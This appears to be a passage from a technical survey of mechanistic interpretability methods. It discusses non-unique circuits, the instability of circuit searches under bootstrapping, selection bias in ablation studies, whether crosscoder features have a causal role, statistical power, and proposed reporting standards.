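The table shows that selectivity was already low when the correlation between concepts in the training data was only 0.1, and raising the correlation to 0.9 clearly worsened it in only one of the six rows. Something other than this correlation must therefore cause most of the side effects. The features that best detect a concept may be the wrong ones to steer with, as Arad and colleagues' work would suggest. The steering strength may also matter.

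If "wait" appeared in every backtracking passage and nowhere else, no method could separate the word from the backtracking without further assumptions. A few exceptions make separation possible in principle, which is a good reason to include backtracking without "wait", and "wait" without backtracking, in an autoencoder's training data as well as in the tests.

Mueller and colleagues also steered with two features at once, and the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² of 0.98 or more). Features can have additive effects even if each one affects several concepts, so this result doesn't show that the features belong to separate mechanisms. For example, suppose one feature raises the log-odds of "positive" by 2 and "science" by 1, while another raises them by 1 and 3. If their effects are additive, steering with both raises the log-odds by 3 and 4, although each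 feature affects both concepts.

Some side effects arise because feature directions overlap, as those for French and rhyme did in the toy example at the start. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) reduced this overlap by penalising an autoencoder for directions that were not at right angles. They then retrained a Gemma model around the autoencoder. In one example, they replaced the feature for "Mike" in a word problem with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still reached the right answer, 624.

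Stronger penalties did not noticeably reduce the model's accuracy on school mathematics. But directions at right angles in one layer can still affect the same output later on, so the penalty removes only one source of side effects. Miller and colleagues tested the penalty by swapping first names, which are easy to recognise from single words. Separating a skill from the words that usually accompany it is likely to be harder.

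## Why the same data can support several localisations

Two groups of researchers can study the same behaviour in the same model and locate it in different parts, even if neither makes a mistake. One possible reason is non-identifiability, which means that several explanations pass the chosen tests equally well. More data of the same kind cannot separate them, so the study needs a different kind of test or a more modest claim. Another possible reason is variance. In this case one explanation fits the behaviour better, but the sample is too small, or too closely tied to the search, to show reliably which one. More data, or data not used in the search, reduces this problem.

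### Eighty-five circuits for one logic gate

Researchers can check every possible explanation of a network only if the network is tiny. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks with a few neurons to compute logic gates. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

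An even simpler invented network shows where the ambiguity comes from:

| Inputs equal to 1 | Neuron A | Neuron B | Output (2A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 4 | 0 |

In one network that computes XOR from two inputs, neurons A and B both become more active as more inputs are 1. Either neuron can stand for OR (at least one input is 1) if any activity counts as "true", or for AND (both inputs are 1) if only high activity counts. XOR is true when OR is true and AND is false, so a researcher could place OR in neuron A and AND in neuron B, or the other way round, and both accounts would correctly predict the output for every input.

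In this network, patching shows which account is correct. Suppose both inputs are 0 and the researcher sets neuron A to 2, its value when both inputs are 1. The output becomes 4, which counts as "true". This fits the account with OR in neuron A, since OR is now true and AND is still false. Under the account with AND in neuron A, the output would be "false".

Patching supported more than one account of how the trained network computed XOR. Méloux and colleagues took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and tried to map each onto the neurons. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, the score used in causal abstraction, including some for each algorithm. They also searched starting from the network, by testing every sub-network on its own. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly, and each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as logic gates.

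The count of 85 circuits may overstate how much the explanations differ, because Méloux and colleagues do not describe discarding circuits that contain a smaller perfect circuit. Some of the 85 could differ only in parts that do nothing. But the mappings differ in which algorithm they attribute to the network, as well as where they place it.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several gates at once had the opposite effect, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Language models have far more parts than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so the toy results don't show whether explanations of language models are more or less ambiguous.

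Nobody can list every circuit in a large model, but finding two valid ones is enough to prove that an explanation is not unique. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few small layers alone. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

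*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a definition that suits language models, in which non-uniqueness is strong if two circuits both preserve performance on a task, within a set tolerance, but share few connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers' search returned different circuits when they varied the input, an effect the paper calls "phantom specialization". Someone who compared only the circuits' components would conclude that the model handles each kind of input in a different place. This may help explain why the grammar circuits that Hanna and colleagues found shared few components but could partly do each other's tasks.

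### Does an explanation have to be unique?

An explanation can be useful without being the only one that works. Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss this reply, according to which an explanation meant to predict or control a model succeeds if it does so, even if a rival explanation would too. Wu, Geiger and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly on these grounds in the dispute over dormant pathways.

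For many practical purposes, such as suppressing a behaviour, an engineer needs only one place where the intervention works, even if there are others. A localisation claim also requires that other parts of the model do not carry the task to the same degree. A second, equally good circuit elsewhere makes that part of the claim false.

Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. The comparison seems too pessimistic for circuits, because two circuits with different components usually predict different results for some ablation or patch, as the two accounts of the invented network did. If removing either circuit leaves performance intact and removing both destroys it, researchers can correctly report that the model has two routes. Choosing the smallest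 circuit is a weaker solution, because it did not single out one explanation in the toy networks and a model need not use the fewest possible components.

### The same search on different prompts

Even if a model has one best circuit, the search may not find the same one twice. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this in GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The tasks were the "Mary and John" task, making a verb agree with its subject, and naming a year later than a given one. For each task they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, with replacement, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. This is a bootstrap. They ran the same search on each dataset and compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index:

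J = number of connections in both circuits / number of connections in at least one

The average was 0.561. For comparison, the researchers also ran the search on entirely new datasets from the same prompt generator. On the "Mary and John" task, the results were:

| Model | Overlap, bootstrap | Error, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 11% | 0.88 | 3% |
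| Llama | 0.39 | 66% | 0.86 | 15% |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.34 | 69% | 0.76 | 22% |

A circuit's error is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. The error was about two thirds for the Llama circuits from the bootstrap, so their low overlap is mostly evidence that the search failed, not that the model has many good circuits. The new datasets produced much better circuits, so the two conditions probably differed in something besides the choice of prompts, such as the number of distinct prompts available.

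Part of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection for each prompt, and its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. With the fast approximation that most circuit searches use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over enough prompts can still identify strong connections. If the standard deviation equals the mean, 100 independent prompts reduce the uncertainty in the average to a tenth of the mean. But connections with scores near the search's cut-off can enter or leave the circuit whenever the prompts change.

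Changing the search settings can alter the circuit found more than changing the prompts does. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of the search, which differed in how they estimated each effect, combined the scores and replaced activations. On the task about years, one version's circuit overlapped by only 0.086 with the most typical of the seven circuits, and on the "Mary and John" task the lowest overlap was 0.071.

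The two circuits for years had 10 and 28 connections, so their overlap of 0.086 means they shared three. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the overlap would have been only 0.36. The circuits with an overlap of 0.071 had 6 and 9 connections and shared one.

The almost equal errors of the circuits for years (20% and 19%) are not enough to show non-identifiability. Five of the seven versions gave an error of 20%, with circuits of between 10 and 23 connections. Either all five circuits work equally well, or the error hardly depends on which connections the circuit contains. Scoring an empty circuit and some random ones would show which explanation is right.

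The circuits found by different searches also partly overlap. For the task about years in GPT-2 small, the researchers produced 330 circuits while varying many settings at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Reporting how often each connection appears would be more informative than reporting a single circuit, because it separates the connections found in most circuits from those found less consistently.

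Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Of the eight combinations of model and task for which they give bootstrap figures, only verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets this threshold. Its overlap is 1.00, but most versions of the search found a circuit with just one connection for that combination. The threshold is also harder to meet for small sets, because a single difference lowers their overlap more. Two lists of five heads that differ in one head share four of six heads, an overlap of 0.67, while two lists of 20 that differ in one head have an overlap of 0.90.

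### Choosing a part and testing it on the same data

A search can also find a convincing part where there is nothing to find. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads, none of which affects a task, and a researcher tests each one at the 5% significance level. The expected number of false positives is

1,024 × 0.05 ≈ 51

If ten heads matter and the test always detects them, the researcher gets about 61 positive results, of which 51 are false. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests, to about 0.00005, keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but makes real but modest effects much harder to detect.

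Correcting the significance level doesn't correct the estimated sizes of the effects. Suppose again that all 1,024 heads are inert, and that chance variation gives each measured effect a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Removing any one of the five heads that seem to matter most will then appear to lower performance by nearly 6 points, on average. If the researcher removes the same five heads on new problems, the average drop will be about zero.

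Comparing the selected heads with random heads does not solve this if the comparison uses the same problems. The selected heads were chosen from 1,024 because they scored highest on those problems, partly by chance, and the random heads were not. The selected heads would therefore score higher even if no head had any real effect, so the data used to select part of a model cannot also confirm that the part matters for the task.

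The simplest remedy is to choose the heads on one set of problems and measure their effect on another, as Huang did for copying and Nguyen and colleagues did for heads whose removal helps. Removing the five heads together on the new problems is a single test, so the other 1,019 heads no longer matter. However, new data can only test the heads that the search found, and the searches described earlier missed many of the heads they were meant to find. The same rule applies to every other choice that depends on the results, including the layer, steering strength and prompt wording.

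Another remedy is to repeat the entire search on data with no systematic difference between conditions. *ChronoLens* (2026), which studies how language changes over time, does this with crosscoders. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for two or more models or conditions, and each feature has a separate direction in each of them. A feature looks specific to one condition if its direction is long there and close to zero in the others, but such features can appear even when the conditions do not systematically differ. *ChronoLens* therefore trains a second crosscoder on data without such a difference, and accepts the first one's results only if it has at least twice as many specific features as the second.

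### Stable features with no detectable role

A search can give the same answer every time, but that answer may still have little to do with the task. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained further on mathematics using reinforcement learning. With a crosscoder, they found features specific to one of the two models. These features seem natural candidates for what the further-trained model had learned.

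To test whether the features were stable, Fujisawa and Kondo retrained the crosscoder from a different random seed. The features reappeared, and this result did not depend on features tied to particular words. They then ablated the features in 100 paired tests, comparing the damage with that from a random change of the same magnitude, and detected no task-specific effect.

Two further controls suggest why. Both compared the original model with itself, so there was no difference between models to find:

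| Comparison | Features that look specific to one side |
|---|---|
| Same model, identical activations | None in any of 12 crosscoders |
| Same model, different texts on each side | 50 to 200 times as many as in the real comparison |

The features from different texts can't represent anything that one model learned and the other didn't, yet they were about as stable across seeds as those from the real comparison. Their stability must therefore come from the data. The mismatch between the two sets of texts is the same in every training run, so each run produces features that reflect it.

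Stability and causal role are separate properties. A crosscoder feature is stable if the training method and the data reliably produce it, and it has a causal role in a task if the model's performance on that task depends on it. A feature for full stops might appear in every dictionary trained on a model and still have no causal role in arithmetic.

Stability is still useful for ruling features out. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained pairs of transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate an MLP layer, on a Gemma model, varying only the random seed within each pair. In a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other run, and across all the transcoders most of the matching features reproduced individual neurons. A claim about a feature without a match may apply only to a single training run. *Unstable Features, Reproducible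 Subspaces* finds that the stable features of sparse autoencoders carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. This doesn't contradict Fujisawa and Kondo's result, because a feature can help to predict text in general without contributing to a particular skill.

Agreement between separately trained models is even weaker evidence. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) trained small transformers from different seeds and a sparse autoencoder on each. At least 98% of the features in one model had a counterpart in another with a cosine similarity above 0.5. But when predictions about what individual components do were taken from one model and tested in another, the correlation was only about 0.5 to 0.7.

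### How large an effect could 100 pairs miss?

"Not detectable" could mean that the features do nothing or that the test was too small. The usual way to tell is to calculate the test's power, which is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. For each of the 100 pairs, let D be the damage from ablating the features minus the damage from the random change. At the 5% level, a two-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting an average D of

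(1.96 + 0.84) / √100 = 0.28 standard deviations of D

Here 1.96 is the threshold for significance and 0.84 is the extra margin that gives 80% power. If the true effect were only 0.1 standard deviations, the test would detect it about 17% of the time, and 80% power would require nearly 800 pairs.

The practical size of this effect depends on how the test measures damage. Suppose each pair is one mathematics problem, and D records whether the model gets it right. If the two interventions produce different outcomes on 20 of the 100 problems, an effect of 0.28 standard deviations is about 12 percentage points of accuracy. If they differ on only 10 problems, it is between 8 and 9 points. The test would miss a difference below about two thirds of these figures more often than not.

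The result makes a large effect unlikely but is little evidence against a small one, and further training often improves a model by only a few points. If reinforcement learning had raised accuracy by 5 points, a test of this size could easily miss features responsible for the whole improvement. A confidence interval for the average D would be more useful than reporting "no effect", just as an upper bound is more useful than a count of zero successes.

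The controls that compare the model with itself are less vulnerable to this objection. They show directly that stable, apparently specific features can arise without any difference between models, so they do not depend on failing to detect something. Fujisawa and Kondo's conclusion that stability and specificity are not enough evidence of a causal role would hold even if a larger test found a small effect.

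### Standards and checklists

Most of these problems have known remedies, and several groups have proposed common standards to get researchers to use them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but that their methods had made them impossible to compare.

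Lan and colleagues want an online platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of published work at any time. The community would turn lessons from these posts into guidelines, and software would track which claims depend on which evidence. Their example guidelines include testing on new data, repeating the analysis with random weights or scrambled labels, training several sparse autoencoders, and checking that changes outside a circuit do not have similar effects to changes inside it. They answer the objection that the field is too young for standards by proposing minimal rules that anyone can challenge and revise.

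The platform has no users yet, but Lan and colleagues built a small tool in which a language model checks a written explanation against ten criteria. They show it on one toy explanation of the "Mary and John" circuit. The explanation met eight criteria and failed two because it lacked results for several random seeds and an account of what happens when components tie during the search. However, the tool checks only whether a text mentions suitable evidence, not whether the evidence is sound, so a researcher who selected and tested heads on the same prompts could pass by describing the result as robust.

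Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, focus on the step from a result to a causal claim. They ask authors to do five things:

- say in the abstract whether the claim is causal
- name the strategy that supports it
- list the assumptions it needs in a section of their own
- test at least one assumption, or say what would count against it
- explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed

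For the "Mary and John" circuit, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains every relevant route and that patching does not open a new one. Stating the second would have raised the question of dormant pathways before Makelov and colleagues did, but would not have answered it. Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections listing assumptions could become a formality.

They applied their criteria to ten well-known papers and found that none had a section dedicated to assumptions, though six discussed some. They then had two people code 30 papers and again found no such section. The second result is weak evidence because the coders saw only the abstracts and basic details such as the title, so they could not have seen a section in the main text. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, scoring 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect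 agreement.

A broader online checklist uses 27 criteria from philosophy of science, neuroscience, pharmacology, measurement theory and interpretability. Its page on sparse autoencoder features, *Case Study*, gives them a clear pass on only one criterion, stating what kind of thing the claim is about. The strongest features come close to the verdict "Causally suggestive", but most stay at the lower level, "Proposed". Low agreement between training runs is one of the main reasons.

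That verdict is hard to use because it covers features as a class. For example, the page lists side effects on other behaviour as untested, but Mueller and colleagues measured them and got poor results. A checklist is more useful for a single claim about a named feature, because an experiment can support each answer.

All three proposals have therefore had some use, but only by the people who made them, and mostly on finished work. None of this work has shown that claims that meet the proposed standards are more often true. Lan and colleagues mention InterpBench, a set of 86 small transformers with known circuits, which would allow such a test. Researchers could search these models without knowing the answers, score their own claims against a checklist, and then compare the scores with the known circuits.
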